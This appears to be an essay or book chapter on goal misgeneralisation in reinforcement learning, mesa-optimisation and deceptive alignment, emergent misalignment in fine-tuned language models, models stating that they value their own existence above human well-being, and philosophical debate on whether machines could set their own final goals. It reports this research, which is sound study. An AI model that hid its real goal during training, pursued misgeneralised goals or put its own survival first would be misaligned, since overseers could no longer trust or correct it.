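Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate the problem in trained agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it scored badly on the reward it had been trained on. The researchers point out that a system exploiting a misspecified reward, by contrast, keeps scoring well.

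The agent did collect some coins, because coins often lie on its path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could have come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their own agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have had a little influence on it.

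Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent find coins everywhere. These results suggest the fault is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

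The coin agent's exact goal is hard to identify. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Their training method uses two components, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to those estimates. The actor kept running past the positions that the critic rated most highly, so the two components lacked the agreement that people assume when they speak of "the goal" of a trained system.

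In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that picked up every key it could find did well. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. Collecting keys was an instrumental goal, useful only for earning the reward, but the agent kept pursuing it when it had no use for more keys.

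Brown and Young (2026) examined more systematically what such agents come to prefer in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with a single target and others with one target followed by another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, many of which no agent had been trained to reach.

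Nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently between such objects, but most of the choices did fit a ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, an agent picks the best over the middle one 73 per cent of the time and the best over the worst 88 per cent. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs. Those scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

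The rankings depended on an agent's whole history. An agent that learned to seek one object and then another kept valuing features of the first, even when they had no part in the second task. Reversing the order of two tasks could change its final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more to these agents than colour. In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Neither team had asked for a preference between shape and colour, but their agents developed opposite ones.

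Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. So a goal that no one specified can still be predictable. But they deliberately used small agents, and they don't claim to have a method that works for large language models, which also go through several stages of training.

### Learned optimisers

Several of these ideas come from a theoretical paper that preceded the experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first distinguishes what people optimised a system to do from what the system optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched for a design that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A hand-written chess engine, however, searches for good moves.

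Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that had learned to search through possible plans and choose among them by some standard, though nobody had written the search or the standard. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", because it sits below the training process, which is also an optimiser. The training process selects networks by the *base objective*, such as the reward, while the network selects plans by its *mesa-objective*, which is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training.

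In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things do equally well in training. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the second network would find efficient routes to the furniture. This is a failure of *inner alignment*, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Even a perfect solution to *outer alignment*, which means getting the base objective to match what people want, would not fix the red-seeking network.

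Their most worrying case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network might understand the base objective but pursue it only as a means to a different final goal. Its behaviour in training would then look right whatever tests the developers added, so moving the coin would not fix the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide to have no children. They call the analogy evocative but say it won't survive intense scrutiny. They also acknowledge the assumptions behind their theory. The first is that training produces networks that search, though they wrote that the conditions under which this happens were "very poorly understood". The second is that the network represents its objective explicitly. The third is that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they admit they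 don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The coin experiment doesn't settle any of this. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. The coin agent may have learned only a set of habits for moving right.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a looser definition, in which *internally represented goals* include representations that a network has learned only implicitly, provided they play a similar role in choosing what to do. This covers more systems but makes the claim harder to test, because someone must identify which of billions of numbers play that role. The paper also explains why wrong goals deserve separate attention from ordinary incompetence. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating them, better predictions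 will usually make it more competent, but if its ratings are wrong, it will use that competence to pursue the wrong results.

### Misbehaviour that spreads in language models

Researchers have no test for language models as simple as moving the coin, because the training covers such a wide range of text and tasks that developers don't know which different goals would produce the same behavior in training. Instead, researchers have given models a small amount of extra training and looked for changes they never asked for.

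Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a limited set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. About 20 per cent were misaligned, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the more capable GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same fine-tuning.

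Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say to teach a class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention in the examples matters, since inserting a flaw that the user requested for a class is helpful, while secretly inserting one into someone's program is malicious.

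They call the effect *emergent misalignment*, and other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which training a model to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks made it misbehave elsewhere. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though a person reading them would have seen only numbers.

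*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers used a tool that breaks up the activity inside a model into *features*, which are patterns that tend to go with a recognisable topic or style. Training on bad advice strengthened features that correspond to disreputable characters, above all one they called a "toxic persona". The model became more misaligned when the researchers artificially strengthened this feature, and less misaligned when they weakened it. On this account, the model learned to write insecure code partly by becoming more like the sort of character who would write it, and so it also took on that character's views on other subjects.

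Such characters presumably come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models whose parameters are public. By adjusting single features, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and return a misaligned one almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this, reporting that a model already had a common structure for such personas, shared by four unrelated subject areas, before any harmful fine-tuning. A rival explanation is that the spread is a by-product of training, in which changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Finding the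 structure beforehand counts against that explanation, but both processes could still be at work.

If the persona explanation is right, it is a little misleading to say that the fine-tuning produced something new. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests the same about reinforcement learning. A language model may behave roughly like a mixture of policies for different circumstances, and training may change which policies it expresses without changing the policies themselves. This also fits Archer and Suhendra's description of language models as plot extenders, under which the fine-tuning has put the model into a different kind of story.

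None of this is strong evidence that the models have unspecified goals. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. Recommending the enslavement of humanity in one answer out of five doesn't mean a model is working towards it. The researchers also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The experiments do show that developers can deliberately train one behaviour into a model and get many others that they neither wanted nor expected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* finds that a small amount of harmless training data can often undo the damage.

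### Preferences that nobody designed

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that language models have developed value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them choose the one they preferred.

Answers could be stable on each pair and still make no sense together. A model might prefer the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like this, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers do. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and modelled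 the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ as

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot's average value is 1 higher than the bicycle's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. Some of their preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen, including cases in which a model put its own existence above human well-being.

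These results are hard to dismiss as noise, but coherent answers do not establish that a model has a goal. Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, and a model that says it would prefer the parrot has not done anything to get one. Human writers rank many outcomes in broadly the same order, so a model that learned well from their texts might reproduce a coherent ranking without caring about the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models are not merely repeating opinions, because repeated opinions would be haphazard, but a good imitation of coherent sources would also be coherent.

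The stability of the preferences is also open to dispute. Models sometimes change their answer when the two options are swapped, so Mazeika and colleagues ask in both orders and combine the results. This is a reasonable way to estimate an underlying preference if there is one, but a model that always picked the option labelled A would appear indifferent between the outcomes, when it was actually responding to the label. Betley and colleagues also found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the format of a Python program. A ranking that a model gives in one-letter answers might therefore not hold when it writes an essay or carries out a task.

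Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training. This supports their view, because the result would be surprising if the model's answers were a collection of unrelated habits. But forced choices between sentences can't show whether the same ranking guides a model when it acts as an agent.

### Real goals or "as if" goals

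A sceptic can accept all the results described so far and still deny that any of these systems has a goal. On this view, the coin agent only turns pixels into button presses, and onlookers attribute a goal to it. Wiener's opponents could have said the same about the draughts program, and people say it about thermostats.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts much of this in his idea of the *intentional stance*, and treats it as a strength. Taking the stance means treating something as trying to reach an objective and predicting its behaviour accordingly, as people do when they guard their queen against a chess engine. The test of the stance is whether such predictions are useful. An observer will correctly predict the maze mouse's route through a maze new to both of them by treating it as trying to reach the corner, but not by treating it as looking for cheese.

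This makes "as if" goals more defensible than the objection suggests, but it also makes them too easy to attribute. Hubinger and colleagues point out that anything has an objective of this kind, even a bottle cap, because it succeeds at behaving like one. Describing a system as having goals is useful only when it predicts more than a plainer description would. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For a path through a small grid, they compared how probable it would be if an agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if a device were following fixed rules. They calculated a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-seeking for a path that led reliably to the wrong square, and about 7 per cent for one that got stuck and wandered. However, they generated these paths for the purpose, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

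In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice that can step left or right, with the cheese on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse goes where it chose three times out of four and otherwise slips the opposite way. Stepping right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with a probability of 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will learn to step left. A clockwork mouse that looked just as purposeful before the change will go on stepping right.

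A thermostat fails this test, although it copes with an open window. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on while the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat becomes an agent only if one includes the people who made it, because they would have designed it differently for a heater that cools. Similarly, they say most systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents only if one includes the training process. Once training ends, the parameters no longer change, so if somebody swapped the left and right buttons, the coin agent would presumably run into the wall behind it.

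This gives some support to Johnson and Verdicchio, who want people to look at a machine together with everyone who built it. But even with the training process included, the coin agent's destination wasn't the designers' goal, because training selected for getting coins and the resulting agent ran past them.

Language models complicate the verdict. Kenton and colleagues observe that people are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions now have different effects, and the same is true of an AI agent. If its instructions say that the payment form now cancels bookings, a competent booking agent will stop using the form, even though its parameters are as fixed as the coin agent's. By this test, it is arguably an agent even when considered apart from its makers. But this result doesn't reveal an unspecified goal, because the agent is still pursuing the booking that the user asked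 for. Finding one would require varying the effects of its actions and discovering that it was pursuing something else, such as the approval of whoever reads its report.

Nobody can yet run that test as a routine procedure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on the work of Kenton and colleagues, criticises their method as theoretical. The method requires assuming that some variables in the model represent what an agent wants. It can also identify an agent in one description of a situation but not in another, even when the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model.

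The intentional stance justifies predicting what a system will do, and passing the test of Kenton and colleagues justifies the further claim that it does so because of the effects of its actions. Claiming that the goal is represented inside the system requires evidence from inside it. The persona experiments provide such evidence, since adjusting a feature changes what the model says, but the features seem to represent characters rather than aims. No amount of this evidence would show that a system cares about its goal, so Jaeger and colleagues can agree about where the mouse will run and still hold that only living things have goals of their own.

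### Whether the system decided

An unspecified goal is one that people didn't give the system and the system didn't choose. Nobody stated the key collector's goal, and it no longer helps to open chests, so it is neither a stated intention nor one of Samuel's subsidiary ones. One can still trace every aim to a designer, since somebody chose mazes with too few keys, but the designers of those mazes no more intended an agent to hoard keys than parents intend their child to speak with a particular accent.

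A child acquires an accent from the speech she happens to hear, without considering the alternatives, and the accent is still her own. Goal misgeneralisation is similar, so "deciding its own goals" describes it poorly. The coin agent never compared collecting coins with reaching the right-hand end of a level. During training, it never exchanged one goal for another that it judged to be better. It also has no means of noticing that its present goal is strange, and full autonomy would require at least that ability.

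The phrase is also misleading because people who imagine a machine that decides will look for a moment of rebellion, and may feel safe if a machine seems incapable of one. The coin agent did exactly what its training had rewarded until it reached a level where the coin was somewhere else. Even if Etzioni and Lewis are right that machines have no will or intent, developers still wouldn't know which goal a trained system had learned. In CoinRun, once somebody thought of moving the coin, developers could find out which goal the agent had learned and correct the fault with a few different levels.

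## Could a machine set its own final goals?

The coin agent pursued a goal that its designers never intended, but it never considered whether to have that goal. People who fear autonomous AI often imagine a machine that would examine the purpose people had built into it, decide that something else mattered more, and pursue that instead. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could do this, partly because some descriptions of it require something that no human can do either.

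### Autonomy over means and over goals

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant used it in 1785 for a will that gives itself the law it acts on. For Kant, a person is autonomous when she acts on principles that she could, as a rational being, want everybody to follow. If she merely follows her desires, she is obeying something she didn't choose, so autonomy doesn't let her adopt whatever goal she likes. A machine that was autonomous in Kant's sense would therefore be moral, and fears about machine autonomy concern something else. Later philosophers mostly kept the idea of deciding one's own principles but dropped the guarantee that they would be good ones. Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or to justice.

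*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, distinguishes *executive autonomy* from *motivational autonomy*. An agent with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal, and one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent is always autonomous from somebody and with respect to something. A booking agent may choose its tools without consulting the traveller but be unable to exceed a spending limit that its developer set.

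*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) also lists where goals come from. Evolution or a designer may supply them. An agent may learn them, for example when it starts to value a means as an end, which is roughly what happened to the agent that hoarded useless keys. It may adopt someone else's goals by obeying an order, helping or making a deal. It may also discover goals by reasoning, but Castelfranchi includes only instrumental goals in this category. For example, an agent that works out where the spare key is gains the goal of fetching it, but its goal of cleaning the house doesn't change.

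An agent can therefore have a goal of its own without being fully autonomous. The key hoarder had such a goal but never decided on it. A fully autonomous agent would be able to reason its way to a different final goal, a route that Castelfranchi's list does not include.

Adopting a goal also differs from having it built in, because an agent that adopts an order could have refused it and needs some motive to obey. An AI agent that carries out some of its user's requests but refuses harmful ones does something similar. But it learned during training which requests to refuse, so it is less independent of its developer than of its user.

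### The finality argument

Many writers on the risks of AI think that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument* and attributes it to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, among others. On this argument, a machine evaluates every action by its present final goal, including the action of changing that goal. Dung's paperclip machine keeps making paper clips for this reason.

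Suppose that the machine expects to make 1,000 clips if it keeps its goal and 50 if it turns itself into a stamp collector. If $U$ is the number of clips and $V$ the number of stamps, then

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] = 1000 \;>\; E[U \mid \text{adopt } V] = 50$$

The machine would end up with far more stamps after the change, but its present goal gives stamps no value, so the extra stamps don't count in favor of changing. However, if a dealer reliably promised 2,000 clips to any machine that made stamps its goal, the machine should accept. It would still be changing its goal for the sake of clips, not because it had reconsidered their value.

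Because of this argument, people fear that a machine with a disastrous goal would pursue it relentlessly, but they also hope that a machine with the goal of serving humanity would keep serving it for as long as the machine existed.

Totschnig considers two objections to the finality argument that he admits are inconclusive. One is that people change their final goals, as when someone leaves a political cause after many years to devote herself to her family, so machines might do the same. Defenders of the argument reply that such people never had a truly final goal, only a jumble of impulses left by evolution and society, with different impulses strongest at different times. They say a properly programmed machine would not have this flaw.

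The other objection, which Archer and Suhendra also make, is that an intelligent agent would reconsider an absurd goal. Bostrom answers that an AI need not share human judgments about what is absurd, and that what people call obstinacy might be a kind of consistency for such a machine.

Totschnig grants that both answers have some merit. But the answer about the human jumble may also exempt many machines. It contrasts humans with a machine programmed with one well-defined goal, and trained systems are often not like that. The two components of the coin agent, for example, did not even favor the same positions.

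### What still counts as a paper clip

According to the finality argument, an agent's goal is separate from its beliefs, so the agent could learn any amount about the world and still want exactly the same thing. Totschnig thinks this is the decisive mistake. He holds that what a goal means to an agent and whether it seems valid both depend on how the agent understands the world.

He illustrates the point about meaning with a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a superintelligence is about to turn all the world's paper, and everybody who might use it, into objects shaped like paper clips. Would those objects be paper clips if nobody could clip anything with them? If the machine concludes that they wouldn't, it will stop long before it has used up the world, even though nobody has changed the wording of its goal.

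A designer might try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Petersen suggests that this could fix the meaning of the goal. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on theories. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so a size in metres relies on current ideas about light and time. Someone given an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, could either give up or try to work out what the writer would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Judges have a similar difficulty with old constitutions.

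This shows that the wording of a goal can't fully determine what a learning machine will do with it. Totschnig goes further and argues that a machine that reinterprets its goal is, for all practical purposes, determining its own goal, since nobody can predict the result. But reinterpreting a goal is different from setting one, just as a judge can apply an old constitution to a new technology without writing a new constitution. Unpredictability is also poor evidence of autonomy, as Johnson and Verdicchio's example of random number generators shows. And a new understanding of a goal need not change much in practice. Scientists have redefined the metre several times without noticeably affecting everyday measurements.

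The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence so rigid about paper clips, but she isn't convinced that this "failure of imagination" shows that none could exist.

Totschnig considers his point about validity incontrovertible. A generally intelligent machine would understand what goals are, so it would know that a goal is valid only if it serves some value or principle. If people told it to make paper clips, it would adopt that goal only if the goal seemed valid given the values it recognised. Totschnig distinguishes four views of where values come from: the objective world, reason itself, evolution, or an individual's own will. He argues that on each view, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that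 source.

A machine could understand which goals people regard as justified without preferring them. It might even sort worthwhile goals from pointless ones more accurately than any philosopher, just as Dung's superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and go on making paper clips. Totschnig needs a machine that cares whether its goal is valid, but he only assumes that anything that understands what a goal is will care.

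Pär Segerdahl makes a different criticism on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog. Totschnig complains that other writers base their image of future AI on today's machines, but Segerdahl thinks Totschnig also projects an image onto AI, that of a self-critical human being. Both images may differ from what people actually build.

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded, which he calls good news, and that the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under our control is also unfounded, which he calls bad news. His argument supports the second claim better than the first. If nobody can predict how a machine will come to understand its goal, nobody can rule out that it will keep making paper clips or settle on something just as harmful.

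### How programmers represent goals

Dennis thinks the finality argument describes a kind of machine people are unlikely to build. The argument assumes a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score, but programmers have other ways of representing goals. In one tradition, a goal is a state of the world that a system either achieves or doesn't, such as having *enough* paper clips. Such a system may have no final goal. A machine with little time or memory may also do better to choose a good plan quickly than to search for the best one.

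Suppose the paper-clip machine settles for good enough, accepting the first plan it finds that should produce at least 900 clips. One plan leaves its program alone and should produce 1,000. Another is quicker to work out and should produce 920, but it overwrites part of the program, including the goal. The machine would accept the second plan if it found it first, whereas a machine that always maximises would reject it.

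Even a strict maximiser could change its goal by mistake, because it relies on a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. Dennis points out that a perfect model would have to be as complex as reality. A machine with an imperfect model might avoid every action it predicted would change its goal and still take one that did.

These cases show that a rational machine's final goal can change, but none of them describes a machine deciding on a goal. A machine that accidentally overwrites its goal has not chosen its new goal, just as a person whose character changes after a blow to the head has not chosen their new character.

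Dennis also considers machines that would change their goals deliberately, guided by values. She imagines a hierarchy of goals with serving humanity at the top and making paper clips further down. When the world has enough clips, the machine switches to making something else that people need. She expects Totschnig to object that this machine isn't fully autonomous, because the goal at the top stays fixed. She is not so sure, because a machine that took up and dropped many projects to serve such a broad goal would seem fully autonomous to many people, and philosophers haven't settled what autonomy means.

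In Totschnig's examples, a machine always acquires its values for itself. Dennis replies that if designers could supply the values, they might get a machine that was both fully autonomous and friendly. But they would have to specify human values accurately, which nobody knows how to do. Existing systems also use values mostly as a constraint. One design she describes, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, can veto a target under the laws of war but can't give the weapon a different purpose.

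### Three aspects of self-control

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of AI, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Wheeler explains that she asks three questions about the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour. The first is how far the agent's own experience has shaped them, so that two initially identical agents may come to respond differently to the same situation. The second is how far the agent generates them itself, without an outside designer imposing them. The third is how far the agent can reflect on and change them.

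Wheeler illustrates self-generation with Craig Reynolds's simulation of birds. Each bird follows three rules: don't get too close to nearby birds, don't get too far from them, and move at roughly their speed. Together they form a flock that stays intact as it goes round obstacles, although none of the rules describes a flock.

Today's AI agents do moderately well on Boden's first test. Training has shaped the underlying model, but every copy has had the same training and the parameters usually stay fixed during use, so copies differ mostly because of their stored notes. A booking agent that has recorded a traveller's dislike of dawn flights will choose differently from one that hasn't, which gives it a little individuality.

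Their result on self-generation is harder to judge. Nobody wrote the model's inner mechanisms, but they didn't arise from purely local rules the way the flock did. Developers chose a training signal that scored the whole system's output, and the mechanisms formed under that signal.

AI agents are most limited in their capacity for reflection. An agent can criticise its own plan, discard it and rewrite its notes, but it can't normally inspect or edit the parameters that make it favour some plans over others. An agent with access to training software might revise itself more thoroughly by fine-tuning a copy of itself, but it would still choose the changes using the dispositions it already had.

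Wheeler argues that Boden's account doesn't quite capture the autonomy that people fear. He thinks a fully autonomous agent has to form its own *life-plan* and revise it as it learns more. Boden's tests hint at this ability but don't require it. An agent could, for example, keep improving its own methods of booking flights and never consider whether to do anything else.

Wheeler admits that it is hard to say what makes a life-plan an agent's own, or whether making one requires consciousness. He therefore turns to a question he hopes is easier, whether a machine could acquire new *pro-attitudes*, the values, desires and beliefs by which an agent approves of some things over others. He cites a proposal by Niker, Reiner and Felsen that human brains acquire them by Bayesian inference, a method, already common in AI, of revising probabilities in response to evidence.

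To see how this might work, suppose that a man gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that painting is worth his time. He then spends a day painting and enjoys it. He thinks the chance of enjoying it was 0.8 if painting is worthwhile and 0.4 if it isn't. The probability that painting is worthwhile becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A puritan who regards enjoyment as a sign of idleness would swap the 0.8 and the 0.4 and end up at 0.33. Both men follow the same rule on the same evidence, but their estimates move in opposite directions because they started with different ideas of what makes an activity worthwhile. The method could therefore let a machine acquire new values, but only if it already had some.

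Present agents probably don't have anything that deserves to be called a life-plan. They can write one on request, but it doesn't normally govern what they do for the next user. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward reviewed the evidence on agency and self-awareness in systems such as language models and found it "surprisingly inconclusive".

Wheeler ends by speculating that full autonomy might make operational autonomy safer. People already hand control to machines that have only operational autonomy, and these machines can classify things in unexpected ways. In one experiment he describes, researchers made tiny changes to the pixels in pictures of cars. The pictures looked the same to people, but a network that had learned to recognise cars no longer classified them as cars. Wheeler thinks a machine would be less likely to do harm unknowingly if it could reflect on how its actions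 affected sentient beings, and especially if it could revise its life-plan accordingly. He adds that the life-plan would have to come from an understanding of and empathy for humankind, not from "psychopathic tendencies".

Letting a machine reconsider its goals would help with some failures more than others. A delivery robot that could do this might abandon a delivery when it detected that someone was in danger. But it couldn't account for danger to a pedestrian it had misclassified as a shadow.

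### Nobody chooses every goal

Totschnig's machine judges its goal by values it recognises, and the man who takes up painting relies on his idea of what makes an activity worthwhile. An argument in the philosopher Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* explains why both need something to start from. Strawson argues that to be truly responsible for what she does, a person would have to be the cause of herself, and nothing can be the cause of itself. He is concerned with praise and blame, but much the same reasoning applies to the choice of goals.

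Suppose a banker becomes a nurse because she thinks relieving suffering matters more than money. Perhaps she chose that value too, because she believed it would survive honest examination. If she also chose to value honest examination, she must have had a reason for that, and so on. Either the series of choices never ends, which is impossible in a finite life, or it ends in something she valued without choosing it. She might have picked a value for no reason, but then it would be no more her own work than a value she was born with.

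Strawson says his argument holds whether or not determinism is true. A random event in a brain or a computer is one more thing the agent didn't choose. A machine's first values come from its makers, but a person's first values come from genes and upbringing, so the origin of a machine's values is no special objection to its autonomy. Samuel made his opponents choose between magic and the view that the human will is an illusion. He left out the possibility that a will could be real without having created itself.

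Some philosophers reject the demand for self-creation. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand, and that this undermines Strawson's case.

### Autonomy without a first choice

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that freedom of the will depends on how an agent's desires fit together, since people also have desires about their own desires. One drug addict hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while another is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire he endorses. On this view, the nurse's compassion can be fully her own because she endorses it, even if she got it from her grandmother.

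Critics asked why the higher desire should have special authority, since she didn't choose that one either. Frankfurt answered that a wholehearted commitment needs no further endorsement. He also accepted that it doesn't matter how a person came to have the commitment. On this view, a developer could train an agent both to pursue a goal and to endorse it, and the agent might then be autonomous. People who reject this conclusion will want to add a condition about the agent's history. They must then explain why training undermines autonomy more than an upbringing, which a child doesn't choose either.

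It is easy to get a language model to write that it endorses its goals, so showing that it really does would require finding an internal state that affects its behavior. The philosopher Christian List uses a test of this kind in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). In his example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm because he wouldn't raise it without that intention, and would raise it in similar situations if he had the intention.

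List says that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those states. He does not require the system to have controlled everything that shaped its character, because no judge requires this of a defendant. He tests for these conditions by asking whether people can explain the system better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A chess computer fails because a simple rule that leads from each position to the next explains it equally well. A system may pass if it is too complex for such an explanation to be practical.

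List doesn't think that a deterministic program rules out alternatives, because the alternatives only have to exist at the level at which people explain choices, which leaves out the details of the electronics or the brain. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. He also doesn't think it's a problem that many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time, and points out that a drone guarding a coastline might make choices for long periods without a new instruction.

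Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela applied the ideas of Dennett and List to two agents built on language models, and concluded that both met all three conditions for free will. But an agent can meet these conditions without setting its own final goals. For example, a booking agent may have a goal, choose between flights and control its purchases while doing exactly what the traveller asked.

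*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for a similar reason. It accepts his conditions as necessary but argues that they describe only functional autonomy, and that strong free will also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals on the basis of values. It adds that this ability needs consciousness and certain emotions, which current AI systems lack. The paper is right to distinguish choosing actions from revising ultimate goals. Its claim about consciousness needs a separate defence, because List's test concerns what an agent's states do, and he argues that free will is distinct from consciousness.

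### What the phrase can coherently mean

If "deciding its own goals" means choosing every goal without already valuing anything, the idea is incoherent, because nothing could count as a reason for the first choice. Neither a machine nor a person could do this.

The phrase makes sense if it means revising a final goal for reasons that draw on one's other values. A defender of the finality argument may reply that those other values were the real final goal all along. That is a fair description of Dennis's hierarchy, which has a fixed goal at the top, but it is less accurate for an agent with several final goals and no permanent order among them. The nurse might question her ambition one year because of her compassion, and her compassion the next because of her honesty. Over a lifetime she could examine all of her values, though never all of them at once. It might be possible to calculate a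 single score that fitted her choices at any one moment, but that score would change as her values changed.

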